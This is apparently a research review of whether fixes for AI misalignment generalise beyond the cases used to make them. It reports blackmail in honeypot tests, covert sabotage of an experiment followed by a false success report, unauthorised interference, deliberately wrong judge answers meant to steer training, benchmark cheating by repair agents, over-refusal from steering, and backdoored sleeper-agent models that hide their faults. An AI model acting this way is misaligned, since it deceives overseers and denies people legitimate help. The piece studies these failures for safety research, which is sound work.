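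This is a poor result for training so close to the test. In the example, MacDermott assumed that a tiny change would make a misaligned model pass, but here training on thousands of examples of passing had little effect.

The researchers then changed how the model produced the examples by giving it extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training on the responses. The model still resisted every temptation in the examples, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations instead of just doing its task. Training on these examples cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 responses, so the difference between 15% and 3% did not come from the number of examples.

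### Training on advice

The other successful dataset consisted of conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice, with no honeypots. In one, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude has nothing to gain and no way to act. It discusses the risks but says that the grid's own teams, its leadership and perhaps its regulators should choose the threshold.

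| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average rate on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, examples of resisting | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with more ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

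Training on the advice produced the same rate as training on the largest set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In the last step of preparing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left that step out, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Neither extra training nor questions about dilemmas were enough, so the improvement depended on what the answers said.

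The honeypots had still influenced the advice data. Claude wrote the questions after reading a summary of the failure, in which a model was willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets and compared them by honeypot score. The honeypots were therefore a repeat test for both kinds of training. Choosing the best of several datasets would make that dataset look slightly better than it is, but it would not account for a drop from 22% to 1%.

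The honeypots were still a more severe test of the advice training than of the near-copy training. A model that had only learned to imitate good advice would probably have failed, since that alone would not particularly lead it to stop blackmailing executives, while a model that had only learned to recognize and refuse this type of temptation would have passed.

### The broader assessment

Anthropic also has an automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of bad behaviour. An AI auditor invents a situation, plays the user and supplies fake tool results. An AI grader then scores the transcript. The version in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) used 830 transcripts and scored them for deception, sycophancy, self-preservation and help with misuse, among other things.

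Kutasov and colleagues gave an older version of this assessment to the original Claude Sonnet 4, to models trained on the smaller and larger sets of near-copies, and to the model trained on advice. Training on near-copies had not reduced misalignment on this version. The model trained on advice had the best score for misaligned behaviour overall.

The advice model and the model trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies both scored about 1% on the honeypots. Those scores alone gave no reason to prefer the advice model, and the assessment was needed to tell the two apart.

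Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Blackmail in the honeypots was a symptom of a wider fault. Training on near-copies removed the symptom but left the fault, so researchers could no longer detect it with the honeypots. As in MacDermott's example, a clean result is then weak evidence, because a faulty model is about as likely to produce one as a sound model is.

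Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one specific trick for getting round a model's rules. Little is lost if the test then stops working as a warning, because there is no wider fault to warn about. They did not think blackmail was a narrow fault.

Their warning also applies to the advice model, whose honeypot score is so low that the honeypots would be a poor way to find whatever faults it still has. It applies less strongly because there is separate evidence that the model's wider behaviour improved.

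### How independent was the assessment?

The assessment was much closer to a fresh test than the honeypots were, but the advice model may have done better on it partly because its training resembled the assessment more. The overall score includes cooperation with people who want to misuse the model. The conversations in the advice data taught Claude to respond thoughtfully to users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, which is fairly close to some of what the assessment measures. The near-copies were perhaps less close, since they taught a model what to do when it was tempted itself.

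This would not explain why the advice worked on the honeypots, which it hardly resembled. The two results together are the best evidence that the advice produced a broad repair, because one narrow lesson would be unlikely to help with both.

The older version of the assessment is a smaller concern, because the models can still be compared with one another if they all took the same version. But Anthropic added a filter for unrealistic scenarios when it tested Sonnet 4.5, and a version from before then would have relied more on scenarios that a model might recognize as tests.

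Earlier results on the assessment may also have guided the choice of method. Kutasov and colleagues say they normally revise a solution until it generalizes to a held-out test. A test used this way gradually stops being held out, as in the experiment by Dwork and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues do not say how many datasets they ran through the assessment before choosing the advice dataset. If it was two or three, the effect would be negligible.

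The possibility that the grader was biased is harder to dismiss. Claude rewrote the advice to match Anthropic's constitution, and in the Haiku 4.5 version of the assessment a Claude model also scored the results. A model that has learned to sound like Claude at its best may get a higher score from a Claude grader than its actions deserve. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the safety report on a later model, also warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

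### Perfect scores in released models

Anthropic trained only two released models on the near-copies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both did extremely well on the honeypots. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts on Sonnet 4.5, half of them with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice without extended thinking and never with it.

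If the 26,000 prompts with extended thinking were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 8,700. But the prompts were variants of three kinds of scenario. If results within each kind had a correlation of only 0.1, the prompts would be equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%.

Anthropic did not report full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5 because the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. Anthropic did mention an almost perfect rate of good behaviour, with "only a handful of edge cases", and later gave the model a perfect score. Both may be true, since Anthropic said the perfect score meant the model never blackmailed anyone, while the earlier result also covered scenarios about murder and financial crime.

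Anthropic changed its approach after these two models and reports a score of zero for five later ones (Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7). It did not train them on near-copies of the scenarios, but the blackmail study was widely discussed online, and Anthropic warns in a footnote that the training text of more recent models may contain information about the test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios, so every perfect score since the repair has a possible explanation other than a general repair.

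Removing such text is difficult. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the usual filters look for matching strings of words and miss passages that say the same thing differently. It also found that training a model on rewritten test questions improved its scores on unseen questions from the same test. Its examples include coding and logic puzzles, so the effect may differ for blackmail. But the finding suggests that holding back some of the honeypots would not have been enough to make them a fresh test.

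The controlled experiments largely avoid this problem. Most were based on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic had finished the initial training of both models before it published the scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that, among the released models, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations unlike its training. A narrow repair would produce this pattern, but the later models differ in many other ways, including other improvements to their safety training. Haiku 4.5 is another reason for caution, because it too had trained on near-copies, yet in October 2025 it had the best results of any Claude model on the broader assessment. Near-copies evidently don't prevent a model from doing well if the rest of its training is good. The evidence against near-copies comes from the experiments with Sonnet 4, where the researchers varied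 the training data and kept the starting model the same.

### Training on documents about good AIs

In Anthropic's third method, Claude wrote articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about its constitution, and the researchers added stories about AIs that behave well. They trained models on these documents before a small amount of ordinary chat training. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, in models with little other training, so they can't be compared with the 22% and 1% above.

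A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues argue against this because the models that remembered the constitution best also blackmailed least. But models that had read more documents would probably do better on both measures even if remembering the text had no effect on behaviour. The models also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Opus 4.5 still did. Since Sonnet 4 had behaved worse under other names, some of the improvement may apply only to the character called Claude.

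OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a less encouraging result two months earlier. It describes three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs face a choice and behave well. Another trained on the same number of documents in which the AIs behave badly, and the third trained on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

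On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies trained on good documents scored best and those trained on bad documents scored worst, as expected. In more realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar scores, and both did at least as well as no documents. When the model acted as an agent, including on coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three average scores were about the same.

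The copy trained on bad examples is a valuable control because it also improved in chat. Without it, OpenAI might have attributed the improvements to the good behavior of the AIs in the other copy's documents. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may have made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model. Kutasov and colleagues report no model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, so their experiments can't rule out this explanation for the effect of their own documents.

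The copies trained on good and bad documents differed clearly on only two chat tests. The copy trained on good documents did better on OpenAI's slightly adapted version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, but the copy trained on bad documents did better on a set of moral dilemmas from fields such as health and law. If OpenAI had run only the blackmail test, the good documents would have looked like a success. An improvement on that scenario is therefore weak evidence of a general improvement, even when the training included no near-copies of the scenario.

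OpenAI's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI used a different model and someone else's collection of fictional scenarios, while Anthropic's documents described one character and its reasons in detail. Anthropic also tested its method in combination with safety training, which OpenAI deliberately left out. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Anthropic's full collection was about as large, at over 300 million tokens. OpenAI's result also doesn't bear directly on the advice data, which consisted of conversations.

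### A search for new failures

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new faults in models from six companies. They invented situations, had an AI auditor simulate them, and read the transcripts for bad behaviour. The Claude models they tested came after the change in Anthropic's training.

In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. The project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the experiment is about to start. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the file that the experiment needed with one full of zeros, so that nothing would be removed. It then reported that the experiment had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly.

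Each of 12 models went through this scenario 20 times. An AI judge decided whether the model had interfered without permission and whether it had told the team.

| Model | Covert sabotage | Interference that the model disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |
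| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |

The five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also committed no covert sabotage.

Claude committed no covert sabotage, which fits a general repair. But in 39 of the 100 Claude runs, the model blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team. That is much less serious than blackmail, because the people in charge can see what happened and reverse it. Still, several later Claude models did the kind of thing the advice data taught against, where Claude had told the power grid's architect to leave the decision to the people responsible.

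In another scenario, Claude models did act deceptively. Lynch and colleagues asked them to judge whether an AI in a transcript had obeyed its operator. The AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. When told that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When told that a "yes" would do so, it was wrong in 3.3%. With a stricter definition of obedience, the Claude judges' error rates fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Other companies' models had much lower error rates, but this doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude tends to care about.

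In these cases Claude seems to act on moral objections, whereas in the original blackmail scenario it acted to save itself. Training that emphasizes ethical reasoning might have encouraged this, but the search can't show whether it did, because it included no Claude model from before the repair and neither of the two models trained on near-copies.

It also can't show how often any of this would happen in practice. Gemini's 11 covert runs out of 20 give a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 74%, but that interval covers only chance variation between runs of one scenario. The researchers kept that scenario because it produced a striking failure. If they had tried 100 scenarios and a model had misbehaved in half the runs of one and in none of the others, the published rate would be 50%, while the average across all 100 would be 0.5%. Neither figure would be the rate in real use, because the scenarios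 weren't drawn from real use.

Sabotage rates are also hard to compare between models because Lynch and colleagues revised the scenario mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so its details suit those two. Another model may have a low rate only because nobody looked for a version in which it would commit sabotage. The fact that Opus 4.5 never sabotaged covertly is therefore more impressive than the same result for a model not used in the revisions. However, a model that sabotages one run in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without sabotage.

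## Repairs tested on cases the repairer did not see: three experiments of 2026

Three studies published in August and October 2026 judged repairs on test cases the repairer had not seen. The first tested repairs made by retraining a model, the second tested repairs that act on a model while it runs, and the third tested patches to ordinary software. The unseen cases range from rewordings of a single request to different tests of the same fault, so the studies also give some idea of how far a repair works beyond the cases the repairer saw.

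### Ten faults, each with a hidden benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the repairs. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores.

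The agents' aim was to raise the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks for the fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, so it was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them.

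The agents knew which benchmarks they were targeting and how the model had done on each, but a separate program did the scoring and never showed them the questions. They could still have found the questions online, because the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web. Keeping the benchmark data out of the repairs also depended on another AI model, which read the agents' code and rejected any method that used that data.

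Each fault had one more benchmark, for which the agents never received a score. Chen and colleagues required it to test the same mechanism as the target benchmarks but with different material. The material differed much more for some faults than for others, as four of the ten faults show.

| Fault | Among the target benchmarks | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Choices in text-adventure games | Other games from the same collection |
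| Privacy violation | Questions about laws and norms on personal data | Questions from the same source on the EU's data protection law |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source document doesn't support | Checking whether summaries are consistent with their source |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in text that the model processes | Instructions hidden in the results of tools that the model uses as an agent |

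At least some of the improvement carried over to the held-out benchmark. For all ten faults, the method with the highest target score also beat the untrained model on that benchmark. If training had made no difference there, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

The size of the change on the held-out benchmarks is harder to judge, because the main text gives only its direction and leaves the sizes to a chart. On the target benchmarks, the best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, while two runs on sycophancy closed 23% and 29%. If the deception method closed 60% of the gap on the held-out benchmark, the repair would be largely general, and if it closed 5%, the repair would be mostly narrow. Either result would count as beating the untrained model.

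In a further experiment, the agents optimized only one benchmark, and the improvement did not generalize. This makes the held-out results more convincing because it suggests that held-out tests, the kind of check Kaur recommends, can catch a narrow repair. It also suggests that a repair is more likely to be general if it is based on varied cases, so a developer may gain more from collecting several different examples of a failure before fixing it than from collecting many similar ones.

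Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set, and they used Petri as the final test. Petri is an auditing tool that works much like Anthropic's alignment assessment, with a judge that scores the worst behaviour in each conversation. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Each larger model was trained separately, so this result is evidence about the training methods, but only weak evidence about how much any one repaired model had changed.

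A monitor also found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score through random variation, and in ten it used training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 attempts, only one of which had reached the top three for its fault.

The repairs probably made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so the check could miss a fall of up to 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within its margin of error, but ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be chance, even though some of the faults were in the same model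 and all the repaired models were tested on the same questions.

An earlier version of the study, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". It also qualifies the claim that the chosen methods preserve general capability, saying that they largely do. Both changes bring the claims closer to the evidence.

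### Human researchers, and an audit used as a target

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to each spend up to eight hours devising a method for one fault from a subset of seven. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no noticeable difference across 30 runs with one and 30 without.

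Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the winning agent method was the best of about 150. The comparison also used the target benchmarks, on which the agents had been receiving scores for hours and the human ideas had never been tested. Part of the agents' lead may therefore come from fitting those benchmarks. Comparing the two on the held-out benchmarks would have removed much of that advantage.

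The scoring was also hard on untested ideas. A method that greatly improved three benchmarks but slightly worsened a fourth got zero, as did one that failed the capability check. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero, though this doesn't mean the ideas were poor. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

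In a separate experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only write training data, and it worked on all ten faults at once. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on alignment, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

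This is a striking result for so little data, but the two scores are not equally good evidence. The agent was trying to raise its model's score on a Petri audit, the same kind of test that had been the final check in the main experiment. Petri generates new situations, so the model could not just memorize answers, but the agent could still find data that suited the judge. There is no sign that Anthropic tuned the released model to this audit. The real gap between the two models may therefore be larger than seven points, and the score does not measure faults outside the ten.

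### Harmful answers and their harmless neighbours

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) examined repairs of a much smaller unit, the single harmful answer. They collected 400 recorded cases, 50 from each of eight open models, in which the model gave usable help with something harmful instead of refusing. The models answered without randomness, so an unrepaired model would fail again on the same prompt. A pass on that prompt therefore shows that the fix had some effect.

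Their main experiment covers four of the models and four steering methods. Steering pushes the numbers that a model computes while processing a prompt toward values that make a refusal more likely. It does not change the trained model itself.

For each recorded failure, another AI model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful aim but change the wording, language, punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five of these copy the structure of the original request, and five use its alarming words in an innocent question.

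Both groups are necessary because a bad repair could pass either one alone. A filter that blocked only the exact text of the original prompt would allow every harmless request, but it wouldn't stop a paraphrase. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts, but it would also refuse harmless requests. Researchers call this over-refusal, and a test made up only of failure cases can't detect it. Google Photos had the same kind of problem when it could no longer identify gorillas in pictures of them.

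This table gives averages for the four models. The harmful prompts include the original one. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Steering method | When it acts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Change on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 30% | 2% | none |
| AST | On every prompt, with equal strength | 90% | 48% | −16.5 |
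| AdaSteer | With a strength that depends on the prompt | 85% | 17% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | With a push designed to vanish on harmless prompts | 80% | 10% | −7.0 |
| CAST | Only on prompts that match a learned pattern | 72% | 20% | −1.3 |

AST does best on the harmful prompts, but it also makes the models refuse almost half of the harmless ones. With AST, the models are only about 1.9 times as likely to refuse a harmful prompt as a harmless one, compared with nearly eight times as likely with AlphaSteer. AST mostly makes the models refuse more prompts of every kind, including those that merely look like the original failure.

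The results for CAST show that a general ability test cannot replace testing on the harmless neighbours. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised the share of harmless neighbours refused by 26 points. The capability checks in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, which included MMLU, could have missed a similar rise in refusals. Their agents' repairs for harmful requests often altered the model's tendency to refuse, so they could plausibly have caused over-refusal. In later runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues did reject methods that increased over-refusal.

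AlphaSteer made Llama 3.1 8B refuse many harmless prompts that were structured like harmful requests, but few that only shared words with them. The refusals apparently depended on the form of the request. An evaluation that used only harmless prompts with alarming words would have missed most of this over-refusal.

In the row without steering, models that had failed on the original prompt refused nearly a third of its close variants, so many of these failures depended on exact wording. Refusals that would have happened anyway should not be counted as effects of a repair. By the formula that Chen and colleagues use, the four methods closed between 60% and 86% of the remaining gap on harmful prompts.

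Canesse and colleagues trained and tuned the repair methods on prompts separate from these, but the tuning set contained all the same types, both harmful and harmless. Good scores are therefore weak evidence about how the methods handle unfamiliar kinds of rewording. A bad score is more informative when tuning should have prevented it, as when AST refused nearly half of the harmless prompts even though the tuning rewarded accepting such prompts.

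The evidence for the trade-off is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the methods. On Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, AST refused only about 5% of harmless prompts and AlphaSteer about 25%, the opposite of the pattern in the table. A developer who chose a method from these averages could not assume that it would be the more selective one on another model.

### Software patches attacked after they passed

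Programmers have long had the same problem with security fixes. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) gives the example of plexus-utils, a library that can unpack archive files. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016, the developers added a check that each file's path began with the path of that folder. This stopped the reported attack. But if the chosen folder was called "target", an archive could still write to a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL", because that folder's path also begins with the path of "target". Rerunning the reported attack would not have revealed this gap, which the developers closed more than nine years later.

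The P2Patch experiment used 101 known vulnerabilities in programs written in C, C++ or Java. An attacking agent received the source code and a description of the flaw, but not the official fix, and wrote a working attack. A patching agent then changed the program until that attack failed. Most repair systems would stop there, but in P2Patch the attacking agent then tried to break the patched program through the same vulnerability.

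The attacker succeeded in 41 of the 101 runs. Whenever it did, the patching agent had to block the new attack as well, for up to four rounds. The patches did not become noticeably harder to break. The attacker succeeded against 41% of them in the first round, 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth, although only 15 programs reached the third round and 8 reached the fourth.

Iranmanesh and colleagues call the 41% an upper bound on distinct attacks, because they confirmed that each new attack worked but not that it differed in substance from the first. This matters little for judging the patch, because if the new attack was only the old one in a different encoding, the patch was even narrower than it seemed. The share of incomplete patches may be higher than 41%, since the attacker had limited time and may have missed gaps.

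To test the patches independently, people wrote attacks that neither agent saw. The official fix blocks 324 of these attacks and fails to block the other 66. The table shows the average share of these attacks that the AI's patches blocked, counting a vulnerability with no accepted patch as zero.

| What the patching agent had | Attacks that the official fix blocks | Attacks that the official fix misses |
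|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw | 78% | 42% |
| The description and one working attack | 81% | 47% |
| The same, plus new attacks on each patch | 85% | 62% |

The middle row has the clearest figures of the three studies on how well repairs carry over to unseen cases. Every accepted patch blocked the attack the agent had used to make it, but on average the patches blocked 81% of the attacks in one held-out set and 47% in the other. The second set is harder partly because it consists of attacks the human developers had missed too.

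Giving the agent a working attack barely helped, since the gains between the first two rows are small enough to be chance. In one case, a flaw in the Java library Hutool, it did harm. The agent that had only a description blocked four of five held-out attacks, while the agent with a working attack fixed the path that the attack used and blocked one. The attacking agent then found no way past that patch, even though four attacks that people had already written would have worked, so its failure was poor evidence of a general repair.

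The results for LoopRepair, an earlier AI repair system, show that a repeat test can be misleading. LoopRepair checked each patch against a single input that used to crash the program. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested 29 of these patches on held-out attacks that the official fixes block. Ten patches blocked all of the attacks, six blocked some, and 13 blocked none. They caution that their comparison does not fairly rank repair systems, because the systems had different inputs and different standards for accepting a patch.

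Human fixes had the same weakness. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, at least one held-out attack still worked after the official fix. Iranmanesh and colleagues examined 23 of these gaps closely and found that developers had later closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years. They reported the other nine, which were still open, to the projects.

### Why software gives a clearer verdict

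An attack on software usually has an effect that a computer can check. For example, if a flaw lets an archive write a file outside its folder, a test can look for that file. For each run, P2Patch records whether the attack worked, failed or could not be tried properly. The third result prevents a broken test from counting as a successful repair, for example when a patch stops the program from building.

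Judging a language model's answer usually requires a person or another model. In *PatchBench*, an automated classifier decided whether each answer was a refusal, and it disagreed with the majority of human labellers on about 7% of 202 sampled answers. Refusal is also easier to judge than sycophancy, which experts define in conflicting ways.

The code also gives "general repair" a definite meaning. In plexus-utils, the check compared letters when it should have compared whole folder names, and a repair is general if it stops every archive from writing outside its folder. Chen and colleagues had no faulty line of code to examine, so they had to decide from the outside which tests shared a mechanism.

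A patch that blocks every attack may still be a bad repair, because it could do so by disabling the feature under attack, which would be the software equivalent of over-refusal. P2Patch therefore reran the programs' ordinary tests, and two reviewers inspected each patch for unintended changes without knowing which model had written it. The reviewers rejected 26 patches by GPT-5.6-luna that had passed the automatic checks. The vulnerabilities were public, so the models may have learned about some of the official fixes in training, and the held-out attacks may have been less new to them than intended.

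### How far the held-out cases were from the used ones

The held-out cases in *PatchBench* are the closest to those used for repair, because their prompts are of types already used in the repair. Those in *P2PATCH* exploit the same flaw through other inputs or other routes into the program. In Chen and colleagues' study, most of the held-out benchmarks come from different datasets, and two of these also change the task format. For power seeking and privacy, however, the held-out cases are new portions of a benchmark the agents were already targeting. There is no common scale for these differences, but they fit Pizzochero and Ratti's view that novelty comes in degrees.

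Test cases further from the original prompt are not always better. Paraphrases are close to it, but they would expose a filter that matched its exact text. Claims about a wider range of behaviour require more distant cases, but a failure on those is harder to interpret. If a model repaired for lying under pressure still lies when a user tells it to, the repair may have been narrow, or the two kinds of lying may have separate causes.

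Chen and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by excluding such cases from the held-out benchmarks. Their results therefore can't show whether a repair for one kind of lying helps with the other or makes it worse. Making it worse is a serious possibility, since they note that a repair for one fault can aggravate another. When their agents worked on all ten faults together, the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them, but that check covers only those ten.

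*PatchBench* has a similar limit. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests might still deceive or flatter its users, and none of the 29 neighbours would reveal it. *P2PATCH* counts only attacks through the reported weakness, but this matters little because nobody expects a patch to an archive library to fix an unrelated memory error. Developers of language models often want to make the broader claim that a model has become more honest or safer. Anthropic's broader assessment of the model trained on advice is better suited to such claims.

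Failures that nobody has turned into a test are a harder problem. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents need a benchmark to work towards, and that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each attempted repair slow to check. Holding back part of a benchmark does not help with these untested failures, because somebody has to know about a failure before writing either the target cases or the held-out ones.

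One of their proposals is to train a model to predict such failures in each generation of models from what developers knew about the previous one. Researchers could test the forecaster on past generations, provided it had not already learned what went wrong with them.

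## When the model may recognise the test

The held-out cases in those three studies were new to whoever made the repairs, but a language model can often recognise a new case as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it identifies a case as a test, it will pass new cases as easily as old ones, so hiding the cases from the developer won't reveal the problem.

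### A planted fault that outlasted safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally on ordinary prompts and harmfully on prompts containing a trigger, which security researchers call a backdoor. Because they had planted the fault themselves, they knew what was wrong with the models. They then tried to remove the harmful behaviour with the usual safety training. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* lists three methods: rewarding helpful, honest and harmless answers; training on examples of such answers; and adversarial training, which uses a program to search for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour.

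None of these removed the harmful behaviour when the trigger was present. Adversarial training did stop the behaviour on the prompts that had exposed it, but *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the models as having learned to conceal the backdoor better. A developer who didn't know about the trigger would have thought the repair had worked. Tests on new prompts would probably have given the same impression, unless one happened to contain the trigger.

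The usual objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the fault was artificial. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that this makes the result more worrying, because if safety training can't remove a fault that researchers know about and are targeting, it is even less likely to remove one that arose by itself. That follows only if natural faults are at least as hard to remove as planted ones, and they may not be. In his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, calls *Sleeper Agents* the harder case because its models were encouraged and helped to resist the training. The experiment shows that a model can test clean after training and still have the fault intact, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

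Later work on whether the result holds is mixed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* concludes that models with planted faults are more confusing than the researchers had expected, and that such results need to be checked carefully against changes in the set-up. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a planted fault survived clean later training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers had planted it by poisoning 0.1% of the text used in the first stage of training. The fault was more persistent in larger models, and it appeared in at most 0.06% of samples on prompts without the trigger. But the later training was ordinary and did not target the fault, and another way of planting the fault made it much weaker.

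### Training against covert action

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of a fault that nobody had deliberately put into the models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. Current models rarely have such coherent aims, so the researchers measured a simpler behaviour, covert action, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They worked with two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini.

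They wrote a short set of principles, the first of which forbids covert action and strategic deception. Hobbhahn describes how they trained the models to follow these principles in two stages. First, the model worked through training scenarios with access to the principles. The researchers kept the runs in which it behaved well and reasoned about the principles, then trained it to reproduce those runs without seeing the principles. The second stage used reinforcement learning. The researchers based the rewards only on what the model did, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well.

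The training scenarios were narrow. Each gave the model a rule and a task it could not complete without breaking that rule. The right response was to refuse and tell someone. Nearly identical scenarios that did have an honest solution taught the model not to refuse everything.

The tests were much broader, comprising 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them, using different methods, and they covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and misreported facts, among other things. Covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Hobbhahn says that about six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every suspected case and counted only those where the model clearly meant to deceive. A looser count would have roughly doubled all the rates.

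This is strong evidence against one narrow kind of repair, in which the model learns only to refuse when a task conflicts with a stated rule. Such a model would probably have failed many of these tests. The remaining failures were rare but serious. Sometimes the model never mentioned the principles, and sometimes it cited them and lied anyway. Occasionally it invented a principle that required it to lie.

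The researchers also ran a milder version of the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. They trained o4-mini to sabotage GPT-5 secretly, then gave it the same training against covert action. After this training, it sabotaged GPT-5 much less often and tended to do so openly. In one case it announced the sabotage in advance and emailed people about it afterwards. The researchers could still find situations where it sabotaged GPT-5 covertly, so the training had weakened the planted fault but not removed it.

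### How much of the improvement could be recognition?

Hobbhahn points out that a model could pass all 26 evaluations by learning not to deceive people, which would help in real use, or by learning to notice when someone is testing it for deception and being honest then, which would not.

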